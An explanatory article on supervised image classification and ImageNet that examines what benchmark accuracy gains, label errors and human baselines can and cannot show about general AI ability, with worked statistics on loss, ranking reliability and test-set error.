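# Supervised Learning on Labelled Data: What Benchmark Gains Show About General Ability

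## Labelled data, supervised training and ranking by accuracy

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which training adjusts a program to match answers that people have supplied. Each answer is called a label, such as "husky" for a photograph of a husky or "spam" for an email. Researchers then test the trained program, called a model, on labelled examples that were not used in training. The model's accuracy is the share it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed task with data, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking of models. The best-known benchmark in image recognition is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which research groups competed every year from 2010 to 2017. Accuracy on ImageNet rose quickly, and people have taken gains of this kind as evidence about much more than image recognition, sometimes about machine intelligence as a whole. How far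 the scores support these conclusions depends on what the training does and what the scoring measures.

### One photograph through a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A computer stores a grey photograph as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and the classifier turns these into one raw score per class. The simplest kind multiplies each pixel's number by another number, called a weight, and adds up the products, using a separate set of weights for each class. Deep neural networks put many layers of such sums between the pixels and the scores, with a simple non-linear step after most of them, but the last layer is usually still one weighted sum per class. A formula called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities.

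A model might give the classes cat, chicken and dog the raw scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, which appear in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation*. The exponentials of these scores are 2.718, 9.025 and 1.350, and their total is 13.093. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of 0.208 for cat, 0.689 for chicken and 0.103 for dog.

Suppose the label is "cat". Training needs a number for how bad this output is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With $y_j$ equal to 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $p_j$ the probability the model gives to class $j$, it is

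$$L = -\sum_j y_j \ln p_j .$$

Only the labelled class contributes to the sum, so the loss here is −ln 0.208, or about 1.57. If the label had been "chicken", the loss would have been 0.37. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the labelled class approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Since softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, lowering the loss raises the probability of the labelled class and lowers the combined probability of the others. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) derives this property from the formula.

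The next step is to change the weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is the predicted probability minus the label, $p_j - y_j$. In the example, that gives −0.792 for cat, 0.689 for chicken and 0.103 for dog. Each weight moves against its slope, by an amount proportional to the brightness of its pixel. Suppose the picture has just four pixels, with brightness 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the step size is 0.1. The weight from the brightest pixel to "cat" rises by 0.079, and the weight from that pixel to "chicken" falls by 0.069. The black pixel's weights don't change. When the model processes the same picture again, the probability of cat is 0.244 and the loss is 1.41.

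Training repeats this step over the whole collection, typically many times and in small batches. In a deep network, it uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the correction back through the layers. After the single step in the example, chicken still has the highest probability, at 0.65, so the number of right answers would not change even though the loss has fallen. The procedure does not specify which properties of the picture the weights should pick up, and any pattern of pixels that predicts the label will lower the loss.

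### Error on the test set and error in the population

Researchers normally rank image classifiers by counting mistakes. For a model $f$ and a test set $D_e$ of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a single answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is 1 minus that share. What people want to know, however, is the expected error,

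$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which is the average penalty over the whole population of images and labels that the test set samples. Nobody can compute it directly. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify using the empirical error as an estimate: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough of them.

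Independence from the model is the reason for keeping the test set out of training. Imagine a program that stores every training photograph with its label and picks one of 1,000 classes at random for anything else. It makes no errors on the training set, and on new photographs it is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Real networks are not that crude, but they have enough weights to do some of the same. The statistical difficulty, which *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) examines, is that the usual guarantees assume a model fixed before anyone drew the sample. Training selects, from an enormous number of possible settings of the weights, one that happens to fit these particular examples, so the error on them tends to come out too low. (A milder dependence arises when researchers choose designs by their earlier test scores. It can widen the margin of error without always ruining the estimate.)

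The condition about a single distribution is discussed less often and is probably more restrictive. For ImageNet, the population is roughly the photographs that certain search engines returned for certain words and that paid workers then approved. The expected error is the error rate on more photographs of that sort, not on images in general.

### From broad promises to common tasks

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem that specifies what the model has to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) includes in its definition that a community of researchers adopts the combination as its shared way to compare methods. The field mostly did without this arrangement for decades, though it now seems natural.

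Supervised image classification is much older than the practice of ranking models by their accuracy on labelled data. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, a machine with 400 light sensors that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes and adjusted its weights whenever it misclassified one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) quotes a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected this embryonic computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The machine had only been shown to sort small images into two classes. In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. That project also fell short, and funding for the field shrank.

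DARPA, the US defence research agency, had paid for much of this work but did not know whether it had led to any progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what people later called the Common Task Framework. Every team received the same training data for one well-defined problem, such as transcribing speech. The US standards agency NIST, acting as a neutral referee, then scored each team's system on data that none of the teams had seen. In a 2011 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the linguist Mark Liberman dates the change to 1987 and describes the scheme as a precaution against fraud that turned out to be very good at spreading technical ideas between groups.

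The framework made claims about AI checkable by narrowing them. A team had to report an error rate on a named dataset rather than announce that it was on the way to machine vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that these narrow claims worked so well that researchers began using benchmarks to support broad claims again, which benchmarks were never designed to do.

### ImageNet's challenge set

ImageNet as a whole held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The yearly contest used a subset, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe in detail. From 2012 it had 1,000 classes and these images:

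| Portion | Images | Per class | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | Adjusting the weights |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | Checking and comparing models during development |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | Scoring entries; the organisers withheld the labels |

No class contains another, so "dog" cannot be a class alongside a breed of dog. The classes include 120 dog breeds. The organisers added 90 of these in the 2012 edition, replacing other classes, to test whether models could make fine distinctions.

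The organisers found candidate pictures by querying image search engines with the name of each class and its synonyms, and again in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, then read a definition of the class alongside batches of candidates and marked the pictures that contained an example of the class. At least ten people voted on each image in an initial sample from each class, and their level of agreement determined how many votes the remaining images needed. Images of Burmese cats, for example, needed more votes than images of cats in general. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

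The workers confirmed or rejected a proposed label rather than picking the best of 1,000 names, and each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. The contest's main measure, top-5 accuracy, partly allows for this by counting an answer as correct if the label is among the model's first five guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess.

### Why accuracy gives an order and "intelligence" does not

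Accuracy reduces each model to one number on one set of questions, so any two models can be compared, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The ranking depends partly on a weighting decision that few people notice. Every test image counts equally and 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so dogs make up 12 percent of the score. A different mix of classes could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but the organisers fixed the mix in advance for everyone, so the ranking is settled within the contest.

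There is no agreed mix of tasks for measuring "intelligence". Suppose model A beats model B at algebra and translation, while B beats A at planning. A leads on average place, with 1.33 against B's 1.67. Now suppose two weaker models are added that trail both A and B at algebra and translation but place between B and A at planning. A drops to fourth at planning, and its average place becomes 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B now leads, even though neither model's answers have changed.

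Real benchmarks show the same effect. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models. He explains this with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining votes, where no method is perfect. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to irrelevant changes. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but someone must then decide how many points in planning a point in algebra is worth. Someone must also choose the tasks, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some theory of what intelligence is.

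### Three meanings of "carries over"

When someone writes that progress on ImageNet carries over to other things, the claim may concern scores, rankings or skills.

Score transfer means that a model's accuracy is about the same on one dataset as on another. An example would be a model that scores 76 percent on ImageNet and 75 percent on a newly collected set of images. In practice, scores transfer poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure and found that models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images.

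Ranking transfer means that models keep their order on another dataset, even if their scores change. The order stayed intact in the same reconstruction. Hardt gives a more striking example in ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to be similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. The main network designs of the ImageNet years ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. However, the researchers trained each design from scratch on ImageNot rather than testing networks already trained on ImageNet, so the ranking that transferred was of designs combined with training methods.

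Skill transfer means that training a model on one task makes that same model better at a different task. For example, learning to name dog breeds might also make a network better at counting the dogs in a picture. Testing for skill transfer requires comparing the same model with and without the training, and a leaderboard does not include that comparison. A field can have strong ranking transfer and no skill transfer, because a design may be good at learning many separate tasks while each trained copy is good at only one.

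### The chain of inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka take their framework from psychological and educational testing. On the view they adopt, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. They write $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$. They state the intended inference exactly, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, they divide the claim of progress in image classification into three inferences, which form the first three rows below. The last two rows extend the chain to conclusions people draw about AI in general.

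| Step | Inference from a better benchmark result | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Same data source | The model does as well on further images collected the same way | Test data independent of the model, drawn from one distribution, and sufficient in number |
| Other datasets | The score or rank is the same on other image-classification benchmarks | Results stable across other classes and image sources, and informative about other metrics |
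| The task in general | The result describes ability at image classification as such | The problem captures the task, the images represent their classes, the metric reflects success |
| General reasoning | The model is better at unfamiliar problems of many kinds without training on each | Skill transfer well beyond images, and a theory of what the tests of reasoning measure |
| Superintelligence | AI is nearer to far exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Gains that extend to nearly every task and continue well past human level |

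Following the testing theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound. On ImageNet, they find the same-source step well supported, with some worry about repeated use of the test set. The step to other datasets largely fails for scores but holds up for rankings. The step to the task in general is plausible within limits, which come mostly from the single labels and the top-5 metric. They advise claiming less and treating ImageNet as evidence about which models classify images better, not about any model's general error rate.

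Falling back on rankings is reasonable for engineers, who mainly need to know which design to use, but it weakens the last two steps. General reasoning requires skills to transfer, and a ranking doesn't show whether they do. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that tests of a language model's capability rest on a theory of that capability and use data that represent it. They concede that psychologists have spent decades trying to meet such conditions for humans.

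To call a model superintelligent is to make a claim about its level of ability. Ranking models by accuracy shows which is ahead, but not how far any of them is from a standard outside the ranking. ImageNet has one such standard, a trained person's top-5 error of about 5 percent. The winning network of 2015 got below it, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records that people sometimes called this result "super-human". The comparison covers 1,000 kinds of object in photographs from the web. Extending it to virtually all cognitive tasks would require a human standard for each task, and some reason to expect that training on labelled photographs brings a model closer to the other standards.

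## How ImageNet accuracy rose, and what its labels limit

Entries in the ImageNet classification contest made five guesses per image. The winner's guesses all missed the label on 28.2 percent of the test set in 2010 and on 2.25 percent in 2017, when the organisers retired the contest. By then, the remaining errors were about as common as errors in the labels.

### The record in two measures

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
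|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Russakovsky and colleagues report the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the last two. Up to 2014, the table includes only entries trained solely on the organisers' images. The organisers changed some of the classes between 2010 and 2012, so the first two rows come from slightly different tests.

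The winners of 2010 and 2011 turned each photograph into hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges around many points, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on those. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the image so it can respond to the same pattern anywhere. It had 60 million weights, all set by training directly on the pixels. Using only the organisers' images, AlexNet beat the runner-up's error of 26.2 percent by 9.8 points, far outside the statistical uncertainty of under half a point. The usual figure of about 11 points comes from the 15.3 percent error that AlexNet's team reached with extra training images. In 2013 the vast majority of teams entered convolutional networks.

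Since the contest ended, researchers have mostly quoted top-1 accuracy, which forms a separate series. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at around 63 percent. The best models examined in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had reached about 89 percent. Google's CoCa reached 91.0 percent in May 2022 and still led the March 2026 list on CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, though the list may omit some results from the almost four years in between. These later figures are less controlled than the contest's, because they come from the validation set, whose labels are public, and most of the leading models were pretrained on much larger image collections.

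CodeSOTA's progress chart uses top-5 accuracy for the years before 2022 and top-1 accuracy from 2022 on. Accuracy therefore appears to fall from 97.75 percent in 2017 to 91.0 percent in 2022, although the models had improved.

### Architecture, compute, data and training recipe

The effect of extra data is the easiest to isolate, because some teams submitted entries both with and without it. It lowered AlexNet's top-5 error by 1.1 points and Clarifai's by 0.5. The contest also had a detection task, in which a model had to find and name every object in a picture. The University of Amsterdam's entries in that task separate the effect of data from that of method more clearly. The team's 2013 system scored 22.6, where higher is better. It scored 26.3 after training on the larger 2014 dataset, and the team's new system scored 32.0 with the same dataset. More data therefore added 3.7 points, and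 a better method added another 5.7.

A better method can mean a better architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers, or a better training recipe. GoogLeNet included layers that shrank the intermediate results, which allowed the network to be deeper and wider with little extra computation. ResNet had more than 100 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. AlexNet's training recipe included random cropping and mirroring of the photographs, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage memorising.

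Changes to the training recipe alone can greatly reduce error. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques, including dropout and a newer rule for adjusting the weights, to a digit-reading network from 1989. Its error fell by more than half with no additional data or compute. Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer, a much newer architecture, with only 1989 levels of compute, and it did poorly. Some architectures work well only with enough compute, so there may be no single answer to how much of the progress was due to architecture.

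Erdil and Besiroglu divided the gains statistically. They fitted published ImageNet results to the equation

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{S}{1-S} + \varepsilon, \qquad S = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D),$$

where $P$ is top-1 accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. $C$ is effective compute and $D$ is effective data. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either holds accuracy down. Effective compute is

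$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute}),$$

and effective data has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. The year terms stand for algorithms. They pick up whatever let a later model do better with the same compute and the same number of images, so they combine architecture, recipe and better software.

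The credit each cause receives for the difference between an old model and a new one depends on the order in which the causes change. Compute, for example, gets a different share if it changes before the year than after it. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged each cause's share over all six possible orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
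|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large vision transformer | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Better algorithms drove most of the early gains in ImageNet accuracy, while compute and data accounted for much of the later gains. Most of the algorithmic gain came from using compute more efficiently. One study estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of four to 25 months. It did not detect a comparable saving in the number of images. These estimates cover models up to 2022 and come from a small dataset, which leaves the effect of data especially uncertain.

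What the accuracy gains show about general ability depends partly on where they came from. A more efficient training method or a faster chip can be useful for other tasks, but a million labelled photographs of dogs and desks are much harder to reuse.

### Why a point at 90 percent is not a point at 60 percent

Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the curve must flatten as it nears that limit, even if researchers keep improving their models at the same pace. A one-point gain removes one error in 40 when accuracy is 60 percent, but one in 10 when it is 90 percent.

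Statisticians often convert proportions such as accuracy to log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong, which has no upper limit. On that scale the step from 60 to 61 percent is 0.042 and the step from 90 to 91 percent is 0.116, nearly three times as large. Progress in the contest also appears to slow less when measured in log-odds. The winners' top-5 error fell by 4.3 points a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 0.66 points a year from 2015 to 2017, which suggests that progress slowed by a factor of more than six. The yearly gain in log-odds fell from 0.56 to 0.24, a factor of a little over two.

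Log-odds don't measure ability either. The pictures a model gets wrong at 90 percent accuracy are a different set from those it gets wrong at 60 percent, and they may be harder or merely mislabelled. Equal gains on either scale need not take equal effort. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the target accuracy. They estimated that the compute needed to reach 60 percent top-1 accuracy halved about every eight months. For 88 percent, the estimated halving time was under one month, because older methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach that accuracy.

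### The trained annotator and the word "superhuman"

The human error rate of 5.1 percent comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the names of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs for each, and asked the annotator to pick five. Karpathy, one of those colleagues, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. He labelled most of them quickly, but some images of dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes each. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8 percent. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0 percent wrong, against 5.8 percent for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right class was on the list.

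In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1 percent. The 0.16-point difference is too small to mean much, because the human figure came from a sample of 1,500 images and sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction. ResNet's 3.57 percent later that year beat the human figure more clearly, but that figure came from a single practised annotator. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautions that its result does not show that machine vision outperforms human vision at object recognition in general.

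Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes, which supports that caution. About 37 percent of Karpathy's errors were confusions between similar breeds or species, and another 24 percent were classes Karpathy had overlooked. Fine distinctions accounted for only 7 percent of GoogLeNet's errors. GoogLeNet failed more often on photographs with colour filters and on very small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem. Small or thin objects caused none of Karpathy's errors. A test with fewer dog breeds and more of these objects would have favoured Karpathy. The human baseline also improves if people work together. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4 percent, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9 percent.

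In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison over a year. They tested five trained people and accepted several labels for an image where needed. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 classes that are objects, human accuracy was still 4 percent higher than the best model's. The "superhuman" result of 2015 therefore meant that a model had beaten one practised person at this one task, and a fairer scoring rule was enough to delay the result by about five years.

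### What the relabelling studies found

ImageNet's workers judged one proposed class at a time, so they could accept a label that looks reasonable on its own but wrong beside a better alternative. Beyer and colleagues show a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". Some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook", have no visible difference.

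*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked annotators to select every relevant label from a short list for 10,000 validation images. Beyer and colleagues covered all 50,000 validation images, using the original label and labels proposed by six models as candidates. Where all six models agreed with the original label, they kept it without review. Five people judged each candidate for the remaining 24,889 images, and for 3,163 images no candidate was accepted. A model's answer counted as correct if it was among the accepted labels.

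Among the weaker half of the models Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. They conclude that a significant part of the recent progress came from learning patterns specific to the labelling process. Most pictures in the class "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which have their own classes. A model that picked one of the correct names at random would match the original label 29.9 percent of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71.1 percent of the time because they had learned which of the correct names ImageNet was likely to use.

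Estimates of how many labels are wrong have risen as checks have become more thorough. Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 test images, or 0.3 percent. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, had people check them, and estimated that at least 6 percent of the validation labels were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 12 percent. Their seven annotators worked through groups of related classes, revised the class definitions where the pictures did not fit the names, and consulted a wildlife database for animals. The three figures measure somewhat different things. Northcutt and colleagues give a lower limit, while Volkov and colleagues count some labels as errors that were defensible under the old definitions.

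ImageNet images with several correct labels are more common than images with wrong labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues that about 20 percent of ImageNet's images have multiple plausible labels. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3 percent of the validation images contain objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

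Models still make mistakes after the labels are corrected. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the errors of models that scored more than 97 percent top-1 when an image could have several correct labels. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, but 40 percent were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

Label errors do the most damage in test sets built from pictures that models get wrong, because a good model's correct answer on a mislabelled picture counts as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a collection of 10,980 difficult images, and estimated that 36 percent have a wrong label. About half the collection comes from ImageNet. Among the images in that half that Beyer and colleagues had relabelled, raters had rejected every proposed class for 39 percent, compared with 6 percent of the whole validation set. A low score on such a test may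 therefore come from wrong labels rather than a weak model.

### Random label errors shrink gaps and keep the order

Whether wrong labels spoil a ranking depends mostly on whether the errors are random. Suppose a test has two classes, and each label is wrong with probability $h$, regardless of the picture and of what any model answers. A model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the label when both are right, which happens with probability $(1-h)a$. It also agrees when both are wrong, with probability $h(1-a)$, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. Its measured accuracy is

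$$(1-h)a + h(1-a) = h + (1-2h)a.$$

With $h = 0.1$, a model that is right 98 percent of the time scores 88.4 percent, and a model that is right 96 percent of the time scores 86.8 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. A perfect model would score 90 percent. The gap shrinks to zero as $h$ approaches one half, where every model scores 50 percent.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If the two models make their mistakes independently, telling them apart with the same confidence takes about 1.6 times as many test images as it would with clean labels. One could instead pay for better labels by having three people vote on each image. But Dorner and Hardt (2024) found in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to pick the better of two models on a fixed budget is to buy one label each for as many images as possible.

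If each label is right with probability $q = 1 - h$ and the models' true accuracies differ by $\epsilon$, the same formula gives an expected measured gap of $(2q-1)\epsilon$. When $q = 0.8$, a single label preserves 60 percent of the gap. A majority of three labels is right 89.6 percent of the time and preserves 79 percent of the gap, which is 1.32 times as much. The same money would buy three times as many pictures with one label each, which reduces the influence of chance by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, so the larger sample is the better choice. This holds whenever labels are better than guesses, because using three votes increases the measured gap by a factor of $1 + 2q(1-q)$, which never exceeds 1.5.

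This comparison uses a simple bound on the probability of error. Dorner and Hardt prove the full result for large budgets, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings supported it for small ones. The result applies to comparing models on two-class tasks. Measuring a model's actual accuracy still requires clean labels, or at least a good estimate of $h$.

The result fails if the label errors favour the worse model, which can even reverse the ranking. Imagine 100 test pictures, ten of which have wrong labels because the labellers share a misconception. Model A classifies those ten correctly and makes three mistakes on the other 90, so its true accuracy is 97 percent but it scores 87. Model B reproduces the ten wrong labels and makes one mistake on the other 90, so its true accuracy is 89 percent but it scores 99. Adding more test pictures labelled by the same people would only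 make the wrong ranking look more certain.

ImageNet's errors are at least partly of this second kind. With 1,000 classes, a wrong answer would almost never coincide with a random wrong label, so if 12 percent of the labels were wrong, even a perfect model could score no more than about 88 percent. CoCa scored 91.0. It must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 3 percent of the images, or a quarter of all the mislabelled ones. Some of these cases will be old class definitions that CoCa learned and that Volkov and colleagues have since revised. Their own results point the same way, however. Switching to the corrected labels raised the top-1 accuracy of models with ordinary supervised training by at most 1.2 percent, but raised that of general-purpose models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 percent. Rankings near the top of ImageNet therefore depend partly on how closely a model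 follows ImageNet's conventions. (How well the order survives on a rebuilt test set is a separate matter, because a rebuilt set can reproduce the same conventions.)

### How a model can surpass its labellers

A model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from, and the two-class example shows how. Suppose the training set contains many photographs of huskies that look alike to the network, and workers have mislabelled a random 10 percent of them as wolves. If the model gives every such picture a probability $p$ of being a husky, its average cross-entropy loss is

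$$-0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln (1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The classifier outputs the most probable class, so it answers "husky" every time. Its labels were right 90 percent of the time, and it is right on all of them. This does not need a huge number of examples. Among 11 similar pictures, the chance that random errors outnumber correct labels is about 3 in 10,000.

A network can learn to recognise huskies even when some are mislabelled "wolf", but only if it treats the husky pictures as alike. A network with enough weights can instead memorise which huskies carry the wrong label. Dropout and random cropping make this harder, and stopping the training early can also help.

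A perfect model would score only 90 percent on a test where 10 percent of the labels are wrong. But two labellers who each make random errors 10 percent of the time would agree on only 82 percent of the pictures. A model that agrees with fresh labels more often than the labellers agree with each other is probably more accurate than they are, provided the labellers' errors are independent.

Beyer and colleagues looked at ImageNet pictures where a model's answer differed from the original label and new raters had accepted only one of the two. The raters usually chose the label over an early model's answer, but they chose the best recent models' answers over the label more often than not. The comparison may slightly favour the models, since models had proposed the candidate labels, although the original label was always one of them. Some of the models had also trained on images from outside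 ImageNet.

Averaging does not remove errors that labellers share. If nearly every labeller calls a husky in snow a wolf, a model minimises its loss on such photographs by answering "wolf", and a million more photographs labelled by the same workers would only reinforce the mistake. If those workers also labelled the test set, the wrong answer would be scored as correct. A model can therefore become more consistent than any single labeller, and more accurate on average, but it cannot learn from the labels a distinction that none of the labellers could make.

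### Labels from measurement

One of the corrections in Volkov and colleagues' study shows a way past this limit. ImageNet's label for a photograph of a snake was "Saharan horned viper", a species that looks almost identical, to a non-expert, to the sidewinder, a rattlesnake of the American deserts. The annotators corrected the label to sidewinder after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. With enough labels based on evidence from outside the picture, a model could learn to distinguish species that its labellers can't tell apart by sight.

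AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, depends on outside evidence of this kind. The structures it learned from came mainly from laboratory experiments, many of which located the atoms by passing X-rays through protein crystals. None came from people judging a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, which people cannot do with any precision.

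AlphaFold was also tested against measurements. In CASP, a contest that has run since 1994, teams predict protein structures, and assessors compare the predictions with experimental results. Freiesleben and Zezulka say AlphaFold's models substantially outperformed all previous methods there, and the work earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Weather forecasting also has the advantage of measured labels, because tomorrow's temperature provides the label for today's prediction. In tasks like these, supervised learning can go far beyond human judgement without relying on random errors to cancel out.

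Measured labels can also be biased or incomplete. If an instrument has a consistent bias, a model trained on its measurements learns that bias, just as it would learn a misconception that all labellers share. Coverage can be uneven because some proteins do not form usable crystals, so experimenters have fewer structures for them. An X-ray can show where an atom is, but for many of ImageNet's classes there is nothing further to measure. The line between a laptop and a notebook, for example, is only a convention about words.

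## How reliably a test set ranks models

A test set is only a sample, so even if every label were right, another sample from the same source would give slightly different scores. A ranking is reliable when the gaps between models are larger than the differences that chance would produce. Chance is a small and well-understood problem for a test set as large as ImageNet's. The effect of reuse is harder to assess, because researchers have tested new designs on the same images for more than a decade and kept the ones that scored well, and ordinary statistical guarantees do not cover this kind of selection.

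### The error in one score and in a gap

Suppose a model would classify 80 percent of all photographs from ImageNet's source correctly, and someone tests it on 50,000 of them, the size of the validation set. The standard error of the measured accuracy, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0018,$$

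or 0.18 percentage points. About 95 percent of such test sets would give a score within 0.35 points of 80. Halving the error would take four times as many images.

If two models are tested on separate sets of 50,000 images and each score has a standard error of 0.18 points, the gap between the scores has a standard error of 0.18 × √2, or 0.25 points. Testing both on the same images is usually more precise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. Only images that exactly one model gets right contribute to the gap. If they make up a share $d$ of the $n$ images, and the gap is small, its standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d$ at 10 percent and $n$ at 50,000, that is 0.14 points.

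In that case the models disagree on 5,000 images. Suppose model A is right on 2,600 of these and model B on 2,400, so A leads by 0.4 points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and one or the other would lead by at least this much about once in 200 tries. If they were tested on separate test sets, a lead this large would arise by chance about once in nine tries.

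Testing two models on the same images ranks them more reliably than testing them on separate images only because the models share mistakes. If two models were each 80 percent accurate and their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on 32 percent of the images, and using the same images would be no better than using separate ones.

Models near the top of a leaderboard can score too close together for a test set to rank them reliably. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, examined a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. They compared the leading submission with each of the next nine on 8,400 fresh examples. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only two of the nine differed significantly from the leader.

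### Testing many models

A standard error describes one score. Guarantees for many models usually start from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any model that researchers fixed before drawing the test set:

$$P\left(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 50,000 images and a 5 percent chance of failure, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 points. For $k$ models fixed in advance, the union bound adds up their chances of failure, which multiplies the right-hand side by $k$. The margin that covers all the models at once is 1.0 points for 1,000 models and 1.3 for a million. A test set of this size could therefore give accurate scores for a very large number of models, provided nobody had looked at any of the scores while designing the models.

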